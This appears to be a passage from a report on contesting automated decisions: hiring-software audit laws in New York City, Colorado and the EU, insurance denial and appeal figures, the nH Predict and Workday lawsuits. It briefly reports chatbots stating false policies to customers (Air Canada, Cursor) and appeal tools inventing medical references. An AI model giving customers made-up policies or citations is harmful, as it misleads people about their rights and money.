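A more serious objection is that nobody may know the error rates. Because of selective feedback, an employer could fill in the last row of the table after a few months but would have to guess the row above it. Cofone and Strandburg answer that a company unable to produce an error profile has already failed a minimum standard, and that regulators might ban the system until it can. Deployers would then no longer be safer not knowing their error rates. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest using each group's selection rates when error rates are missing, but that brings back the weaknesses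 of the impact ratio. Their suggestion of reviewing a sample of cases more closely is better, though in hiring the sample would have to include randomly chosen rejected applicants.

Cofone and Strandburg concede that auditors can also fail the public, and recommend paying attention to who funds them. A two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, by Duflo and colleagues (2013), suggests that funding can matter. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The experimenters assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement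 came from the funding alone.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not cover age, although age discrimination is central to the Workday lawsuit.

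Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, though a low one may help someone sue under other laws. Employers can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which removed about a fifth of the ratios in the audits that *Null Compliance* examined. They can also leave out some time periods if they say so. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list demographic coverage and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They work for a company that sells audits, so they would gain from stricter rules, but these omissions support their criticism.

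The law's greatest weakness is that employers largely decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer can say that its recruiter gives the score and experience equal weight, and an applicant has no way to find out whether the recruiter simply follows the score. A human reviewer who checks very little could thus also help an employer avoid an audit.

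For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The 95% of employers in these figures did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have used it in ways the law does not cover. Others may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts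 Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may simply have stopped using the tool. The most likely explanation is that employers tend to publish good results and hide bad ones, as the calculation above predicts, but the study cannot prove this.

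### How the city enforced the law

The fines are probably large enough to change that calculation. According to Mills, they are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. In the earlier example, the realistic deployer loses $6,000 by commissioning an audit that may become evidence. If it expected to pay that yearly maximum whenever the city caught it, a 1.1% chance of being caught would make the audit worthwhile. The overconfident deployer would need a 2.3% chance.

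New York City seems to have made enforcement very unlikely. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

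The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as auditor independence and data quality. The department knew about all 32 because they had published audits, so its review missed companies that had posted nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but because it waits for complaints and rarely receives them, it would see little evidence either way. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a way to find unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt say that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, whereas *Null Compliance*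 says that the law gives it no such investigative powers. If *Null Compliance* is right, the city needs to change the law as well as how the department enforces it.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, describes a department with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. The warning covers the department's work in general, so it is weak evidence about how the department will treat hiring software. The city is also developing a broader plan to regulate AI's effects on workers and consumers, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

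### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed a law that would have required more of deployers than New York City's does, but replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 AI Act would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination and complete impact assessments, which set out a system's likely harms and how the company will deal with them. Businesses objected to the law. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the state postponed it from February to June 2026 and that a federal court blocked its enforcement in April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company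 xAI delays it.

The replacement covers important decisions about jobs, insurance, housing, credit and several other matters. If a garden-centre chain in Colorado rejected Carol in 2027, it would have 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. She could then ask for her data, correct the date and request a human review. Nobody would have to check whether the software had misread other people's CVs. Colorado has in effect replaced a duty to look for errors with a right to complain about them, so its law will work well only if many rejected applicants use that right.

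Deployers face fairly mild consequences for breaking Colorado's new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law creates no new right for individuals to sue. But it voids contract clauses that protect a company from liability for its own discriminatory use of decision-making software, as Holland & Knight (2026) explains. A deployer that can no longer pass that liability to its vendor has more reason to test the software it buys.

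The EU still requires impact assessments, but its AI Act exempts most private employers. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use high-risk AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe who it will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator of the results. The duty begins on 2 December 2027, having been postponed along with the Act's rules on human oversight.

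A private employer in the EU may still need to do an impact assessment, because the general data protection rules require one when automated profiling leads to decisions with serious effects on people. The employer does not have to publish it, but must consult the regulator if a high risk remains. An impact assessment can make a company consider a problem before it harms anyone. New York City's audits do this less well because they examine past results. But a company could list false rejections as a risk in its assessment, promise that recruiters will watch for them, and never measure how many there are.

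### Whether audits narrow the trust gap

An audit could narrow the trust gap by making managers less confident or applicants more confident, but applicants first have to see the results. The students in *Null Compliance* clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for an audit report, often without finding one. The 18 employers had posted only 13 different reports between them, and none explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. *New Research*, by Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that helped with the study, concludes that applicants cannot be expected to find or use these documents.

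Wang and colleagues' experiment avoided this difficulty by telling job seekers directly whether an independent body had audited each imaginary hiring system for bias. A large cut in wrongful rejections influenced their choices more than four times as much as an audit did. Applicants seem to care more about how often a system wrongly rejects people than about whether someone has checked it for bias. If so, publishing an error profile might earn more trust than publishing an impact ratio, provided that applicants believed the figures. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with more confidence in institutions and safeguards tend to trust AI more, which suggests that applicants would more readily believe an auditor the employer had not chosen. Nobody in Wang and colleagues' experiment saw a real audit report, so it cannot settle whether an error profile would earn more trust.

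A favourable audit report might even widen the gap in trust. A manager who reads that her software has an impact ratio of 0.95 may conclude that it rejects few good applicants, but the ratio does not measure that. She would then trust the software more, while the applicants it rejected would probably never see the report.

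## Appealing an insurance denial or a chatbot's answer

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, it usually has to explain why and tell the patient how to appeal. The garden-centre chain did not do this for Carol. Some of these insurers must also report how many patients appeal and how often they win. These figures make health insurance one of the best places to test premise 4, that few affected people contest the results.

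### When an appeal is worth making

In an invented case, Ruth Delgado, who is 78, is in hospital with a broken hip. Her doctor asks her insurer to pay for ten days in a nursing facility at $400 a day, and the insurer refuses. An appeal would take her daughter about ten hours of phone calls and paperwork, which the family values at $300. They will appeal if

*believed chance of success × value of winning > cost of appealing*

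Winning is worth $4,000, so an appeal makes sense if they think their chance of winning is above 7.5%. If the dispute were over a single day, they would need to be 75% sure of winning. They would not appeal a $200 refusal even if they were certain the insurer was wrong.

An appeal can also put a person's health and money at risk. Ruth may fall again if she goes home to wait for an answer. If she pays for the facility herself and then loses the appeal, she will not get the money back.

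Distrust can make an appeal more or less likely. To win, Ruth needs the insurer to have made a mistake and somebody to correct it, so her believed chance of success is roughly the chance that the denial is wrong multiplied by the chance that an appeal would put it right. Three patients with the same denial might see it like this:

| Patient's attitude | Chance the denial is wrong | Chance an appeal would correct it | Believed chance of success |
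|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the insurer | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Distrusts its software but trusts its appeals | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Distrusts the whole company | 60% | 10% | 6% |

With a threshold of 7.5%, only the second patient appeals. The first thinks the insurer is probably right and the third thinks the process is rigged, so the insurer hears from neither. A manager who takes a low appeal rate as a sign of satisfaction could be badly wrong. If customers who distrust the software also come to distrust the people who handle appeals, the company may even get fewer complaints, and its managers may become more confident.

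### What 4.1 million denials show

The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which about 33 million mostly older Americans get their public health insurance. Nearly all members need the insurer's permission, called prior authorisation, for some expensive kinds of care. KFF, a health policy research non-profit, analysed the insurers' reports to the government. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

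| For every 1,000 denials in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 93 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 |
| Not appealed | 885 |

Insurers thus reversed about 9% of all their denials. Nobody knows how many of the 885 denials that people didn't appeal were wrong. If none were, the reversals would account for nearly all the mistakes. If insurers would have overturned those 885 as often as the ones people appealed, about 81% of all denials would have been wrong.

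The truth is probably somewhere in between, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But this isn't certain, since the sickest patients may have strong cases and little energy for paperwork.

The true share of mistaken denials could also be below 9%. Some of the original requests lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal, and refusing an incomplete request is not necessarily a mistake, though the patient still has to wait for treatment. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved, so they cannot show whether AI makes insurers' decisions better or worse.

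Comparing insurers by their denial rates alone can mislead. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Humana only 5.8%, but Humana received more than twice as many requests per member, so each insurer denied about 128 requests per 1,000 members.

Premise 4 holds here in the sense that patients leave nearly nine in ten denials unchallenged. Satisfaction probably doesn't fully explain this, since about two-thirds of people on Medicare told KFF's pollsters that delays and denials by insurers are a major problem. Appeals have become somewhat more common, up from 7.5% of denials in 2019. The rate ranges from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS.

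Even so, 11.5% of 4.1 million denials is about 470,000 appeals a year, and insurers changed their decision in about 380,000 of them. If a large insurer remains overconfident in its software, it can't reasonably blame a lack of complaints.

### Whether independent review makes insurers look harder

Since 2026, insurers in several other government-supervised markets have had to publish similar percentages. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures from the largest insurers in three markets, including Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance.

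| 2025 | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned | Automatic independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | No |
| ACA Marketplace | 18% | 43% | No |

The newer figure of 67% leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so it does not prove that Medicare Advantage insurers became stricter on appeal after 2024. The new rules also do not require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can work out what share of all 2025 denials they reversed.

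The last column may explain some of the difference between the markets. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In the other two markets, outside medical review is not automatic. The inspector general of the federal health department has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may look more closely at a first appeal because they know an outsider will see the case if they refuse again.

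The comparison supports that idea only weakly. The three markets cover different patients and treatments, and insurers differ widely within each market. UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid, which had no automatic review, while the other Medicaid insurers in the comparison overturned between 22% and 48%. In Medicare Advantage, where every insurer is subject to the review, Kaiser overturned only 40%.

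The inspector general's figures on care after a hospital stay point to the same problem. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises them. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
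| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

All three kinds of care come under the same review system, yet the success rate ranges from 36% to 95%. Something else must also affect the rate, perhaps how clear the medical rules are or how much the care costs.

The 95% reversal rate for nursing facilities has two possible explanations. Insurers may routinely refuse care that patients need, or they may reverse almost any denial that is appealed, because losing before the independent reviewer would lower their star rating, the government's public score for each plan. In the second case, a reversal is weak evidence that the denial was wrong.

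Automatic review also does nothing for patients who never appeal. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023. If an insurer wrongly refused 100 such stays, about 18 patients would appeal and 17 would win. The insurer would avoid paying for the other 83 stays, saving about $1.3 million. Each appeal would have to cost it about $74,000, in staff time and damage to its rating, to cancel that saving. The true saving is smaller, because the insurer may pay for nursing visits at home or another hospital stay. But even with the review, the insurer probably still gains financially from wrongful denials.

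A regulator could deal with this by sending the independent reviewer a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. With 500 cases, it could estimate the share of wrong denials to within about four percentage points. That estimate would replace the unknown in the first table, and the sampling would give insurers a reason to take care over patients who are unlikely to complain.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

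Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a Wisconsin nursing facility for the first 20 days of July, then stopped because it considered further care there medically unnecessary. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023. His estate now leads a group of patients and families suing UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota.

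The lawsuit, filed in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with six million others in a database to estimate how long she will need care. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment. It also alleges that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed those who did not.

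The most widely repeated claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure rests on the complaint's allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, but that rate covers only the denials that people appealed. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole reversed 81% of appealed denials but only 9% of all denials.

The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a KFF study of the ACA Marketplace. The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage is far higher. If both of the complaint's figures were right, UnitedHealth would have reversed fewer than one denial in 500, which is far too few to show how often the rest were wrong. Independent reviewers also sided with the company in several of the plaintiffs' own appeals, though patients who lost their appeals were presumably more likely to sue.

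The complaint is more persuasive about the burden of appealing. Glennette Kell, who could not walk after leg surgery, appealed when UnitedHealth stopped paying for her nursing care in September 2023. According to the complaint, a second denial arrived on 26 September, the day before an independent reviewer decided in her favour. She lost her next appeal and paid about $10,000 herself. After another operation that November, her doctor again recommended a nursing facility, but she went home because she expected UnitedHealth to refuse. If that account is right, her distrust spared the company a request, a denial and an appeal, none of which would appear in its statistics.

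Winning an appeal does not always restore what the patient lost. Darlene Buckner went home after heart surgery because UnitedHealth had refused to pay for rehabilitation. A hospital case worker appealed for her and won the next day. But Buckner had already left the hospital and needed a new referral, so she did not reach the nursing facility until five days after going home. According to the complaint, her condition worsened in the meantime.

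UnitedHealth denies nearly all of this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that only doctors employed as medical directors can refuse care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly people such as nurses and physiotherapists, may approve a stay but not deny it. They use the software to plan for a patient's return home and to help choose when to review whether she still needs to stay.

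Even by UnitedHealth's account, the software could affect who gets a denial. If it predicts 14 days for one patient and 25 for another, the first may face a review 11 days sooner, and patients can be denied only after a review. UnitedHealth says the coordinator has the final say over the dates, but coordinators would be less free to use that discretion if managers really punished them for departing from the prediction.

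In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides most state law about these plans. The two remaining claims rest on UnitedHealth's own insurance documents, in which the company says its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) also excused the patients from completing Medicare's four levels of appeal before suing. At that stage the judge had to assume their allegations were true. If, as the patients alleged, UnitedHealth followed every successful appeal with a new denial and paid the few patients who got near the final level, hardly anyone could finish the process.

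In a similar case in Kentucky, the insurer has used patients' successful appeals in its own defence. The *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) argues that appeals cannot be futile if the plaintiffs have won some. Patients cite such reversals as evidence that the denials are unreliable, but the same reversal could also show that appeals work, as insurers claim.

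In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents that could show how it used nH Predict. These include records, going back to November 2017, of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who handle care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, who sat on the board, what the software's designers wanted it to achieve, and how much the company expected to save on this kind of care by buying naviHealth. The plaintiffs will not get the software's source code or underlying data.

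If the board measured how often nH Predict's estimates were too short, UnitedHealth had evidence for or against its confidence in the tool. Otherwise, the company was trusting a tool it had not tested on the people most affected. The staff records should show whether coordinators lost pay or jobs for disagreeing with the software.

The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth's staff began reviewing UnitedHealth's cases when the company adopted the software, so either or both could have caused the increase.

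The case is moving slowly, and several of the original plaintiffs have died. UnitedHealth got an extra month to produce the documents because some were nearly nine years old, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In September 2026 the court moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed the same month, UnitedHealth Group again rejects the central allegations and points out that the court has not allowed the patients to sue on behalf of everyone affected. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict caused anyone to lose care.

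### Laws that leave refusals to a doctor

Several American states have banned insurers from letting AI refuse care by itself. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The act also requires software used in the decision to consider the patient's own medical history, not only group data. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each such denial. Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own limits in 2025.

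These laws would not have helped Lokken, because the Medicare Act overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Federal law also exempts most health plans in which employers pay their staff's medical bills directly, as many large employers do, from state insurance laws. But in February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they cannot end someone's care based only on a predicted length of stay.

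A doctor's signature also guarantees little if the doctor has no time to read the file. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the insurer Cigna used a system that let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry, and Cigna is contesting the case. If the allegation is true, Cigna had doctors approve each denial but left the decision to software. A state could prevent this more directly by requiring insurers to record how long the doctor spent on each denial.

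Banning automatic refusals while allowing automatic approvals still makes sense, because patients do not need protection from a quick approval and insurers already have good reason to check the claims they pay. The home insurer Lemonade works roughly this way. Its chatbot takes details of a claim and can pay some claims within seconds, but the company has said since 2021 that it does not let AI reject claims.

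### When a chatbot gives the answer

Lemonade's chatbot makes a decision when it pays a claim, but many customer chatbots only give information, such as what a policy covers or how to ask for a refund. A formal denial comes with a letter, a deadline and often a right of appeal. If a chatbot wrongly tells a policyholder that her insurance excludes water damage, she gets none of these, and statistics like KFF's don't count her case.

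A Canadian case shows that a company can still be liable for such an answer. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the site that said the airline did not give the reduction after the journey. Moffatt paid about C$1,640 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto, and Air Canada then refused his claim.

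Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of his conversation with its chatbot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered him only a C$200 voucher. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found the airline negligent, holding that a company is responsible for all the information on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no evidence about how the chatbot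 worked, so it may have been a simple script with no modern AI.

Few customers would have taken the dispute as far as Moffatt did. He asked for C$880 and had to pay a C$125 fee, refundable only if he won. If the dispute took 20 hours and he valued each at C$25, he needed to be about 62% sure of winning for the claim to be worth bringing. A screenshot of the chat could make him that confident, but a customer who had not saved the chat would have had much less reason to try.

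The ruling therefore gives a company only a modest reason to check its chatbot. If one misled passenger in 50 won C$812, each wrong answer would cost the airline about C$16 in compensation on average, while the other 49 passengers would each overpay by several hundred dollars. The bad publicity may have cost Air Canada more than the award.

Publicity can also get a wrong answer corrected much faster than a tribunal can. In April 2025 the support chatbot of Cursor, a tool for programmers, told customers that a new policy limited them to one device. The policy did not exist, and a technical fault was logging them out. Customers discussed the answer online and some cancelled their subscriptions. Within days the company apologised and corrected the answer. These customers could easily switch to a competitor and knew where to find one another, whereas a policyholder who gets a wrong answer about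 water damage usually can't do the first and doesn't know the second.

Insurers also use language models to write to people with claims. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that AI drafts most of the emails that the American insurer Allstate sends about claims, and that staff check them before they go out. The company said the AI's drafts contained less jargon and more empathy than its employees' emails. Clearer emails could help customers see when the insurer has made a mistake, though a kinder tone could also persuade them to accept it.

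### Getting through to a person

A customer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot usually looks for a human first, and a company can reduce complaints by making one hard to reach. A passenger who values her time at $25 an hour and thinks she has an even chance of recovering $80 will spend one hour trying, but not two. If she gives up, the company saves the refund and the cost of the call. Its records also improve, because many firms judge a chatbot by the share of conversations that end without a member of staff, and that share includes customers who gave up.

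Companies can therefore easily overestimate their chatbots. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union replied that calls were rising and that managers had to answer phones. The bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised. The correction came from employees, who could see the queue of waiting callers and had a union to speak for them.

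The payments company Klarna had boasted that its AI assistant did the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered the quality of its service, and that customers should always be able to reach a human. An insurer has less reason to offer that access, since a customer with an open claim cannot take it to a competitor.

Some governments now require companies to let customers reach a person. A Spanish law from December 2025 lets customers of large firms insist on speaking to a human and sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. Firms have until the end of December 2026 to adapt. EU rules that apply from June 2026 let people buying insurance or other financial services online ask for a person if the company uses a chatbot to explain the contract. Such rules make complaining easier, but they help only if the person who answers can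 change the result, and an employee who can see only the chatbot's answer will probably repeat it.

### Software that writes the appeal

Patients have also started using AI to appeal denials. Fight Health Insurance, which the programmer Holden Karau launched in 2024, drafts an appeal from the denial letter and the patient's details. Counterforce Health offers a similar service for free, and Claimable charges about $40 an appeal.

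These tools mainly reduce the work of appealing. If one cut the time Ruth's family needed from ten hours to one, their cost would fall from $300 to $30, and they would need less than a 1% chance of winning for an appeal to be worthwhile. All three patients in the earlier table would then appeal, including the one who thinks the process is rigged. By making appeals easier, the company could therefore hear complaints from people who no longer trust it, without having to regain their trust first.

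Claimable says it wins around 80% of its appeals, about the same as the 80.7% that Medicare Advantage patients and doctors won in 2024, mostly without such help. The comparison is rough, because Claimable chooses which treatments to cover and many of its customers have other kinds of insurance. To find out whether the letters help, researchers would need to give the tool to some patients at random and compare their results with those of the other patients. The letters can contain invented medical references, so the patient or her doctor has to read them before sending.

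More appeals would also change what insurers' figures mean. If cheap appeal letters had doubled the number of appeals in 2024, and half of the extra appeals had succeeded, insurers would have reversed about 150 of every 1,000 denials instead of 93. But the share of appeals that succeeded would have dropped from 81% to 65%, and an insurer could present that drop as proof that its denials had become more accurate.

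## What rejected applicants do: sue, withdraw or try to fool the software

Unlike Ruth Delgado, Carol wasn't told why she was rejected or how to appeal. Some rejected applicants do sue. Others avoid employers that use AI, or try to fool the software.

### Why one applicant can seldom sue

Applicants first have to find out that software helped judge them. Greenhouse surveyed 2,950 active job seekers in 2026, and 70% said nobody had clearly told them beforehand that AI would evaluate them, according to Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026). About one in five found out only when the interview began.

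Carol then needs a legal claim, and a mistake alone seldom gives her one. Employers may generally reject the best candidate for a poor reason, unless that reason is unlawful, such as race, sex, disability or age. She could ask the chain for the personal data it holds on her, which is free in Britain, and the reply might reveal the wrong date. By then somebody else would probably have the job. The reply also wouldn't show how the software had treated other applicants, which she would need to know to prove discrimination.

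Cost is the next obstacle. Suppose an American aged 52 suspects that a screening tool marks down older people, and the job she missed was worth $20,000 to her. To prove it, she would need records on thousands of applicants, a statistician and several years of lawyers' time. That might cost $1 million, so she would lose money by suing even if she were certain to win.

Now suppose 15,000 people sue together and would receive $2,000 each on average, or $30 million in total. The average is lower than her $20,000 because most of them would not have got the job under a fair system either. Lawyers who pay the costs themselves in return for a third of the award would take the case if they thought it had more than a 10% chance of success.

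A group can also prove things that one person cannot. If a tool rejects one 52-year-old woman, nobody can tell whether her age mattered. But if it advances 14% of 10,000 applicants over 40 and 17% of 10,000 younger ones, the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

### Discrimination without intent

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma for jobs people could do well without one. The rule applied to everybody but excluded far more Black applicants than White ones.

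People who sue over disparate impact have to show a significant disparity between groups and show that a specific practice caused it. The employer can then defend a practice that disadvantages one race or sex by proving that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. In an age case, the employer only has to show that the practice is based on a reasonable factor other than age.

This kind of claim suits software because nobody has to prove what its developers intended. But it covers only errors that affect one group more than another. Suppose a tool rejects every CV with two columns and advances 20% of the rest. If 30% of applicants over 40 use two columns and 15% of younger ones do, the tool advances 14% of the older group and 17% of the younger, as in the example above. If both groups used two columns equally often, the tool could reject just as many good applicants, and none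 of them would have a claim for age discrimination.

The federal government has largely stopped helping people bring such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces employment discrimination law, supported the applicants early in the Workday lawsuit. It cited its own guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from enforcing disparate impact rules.

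On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, arguing in a memo that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). Attorneys general from 14 states replied in September that the disparate impact doctrine remains valid and that they can enforce it under their own laws.

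Neither the order nor the memo repeals anything, so applicants can still sue under the disparate impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. But they have lost a free investigator who could demand an employer's records, so they depend more on private lawyers and on courts letting them sue as a group.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. One was a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another employer's rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

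Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He sued Workday in February 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. The court dismissed the suit in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. It let him try again, and he added the argument that Workday was the employers' agent, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

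That argument succeeded in July 2024. Federal law forbids discrimination by employers and "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. A company that makes spreadsheet software is not an agent when an employer uses the software to filter applicants by birth date, because the software takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's software does take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

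Lin tested the idea with a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know about this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had given no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, but she let the disparate impact claims continue.

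Lin relied partly on the number of rejections, which she compared to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified people like Mobley. The strength of that evidence depends on how often qualified applicants normally pass the first screening. If 10% pass, the chance of 100 rejections in a row is about one in 38,000. If 3% pass, it is about one in 21. A single weak line on his CV could also have led to many of the rejections. His record was enough for the case to proceed because Lin had to assume at that stage that his allegations were true, but only figures for large groups could show what the software did.

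### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

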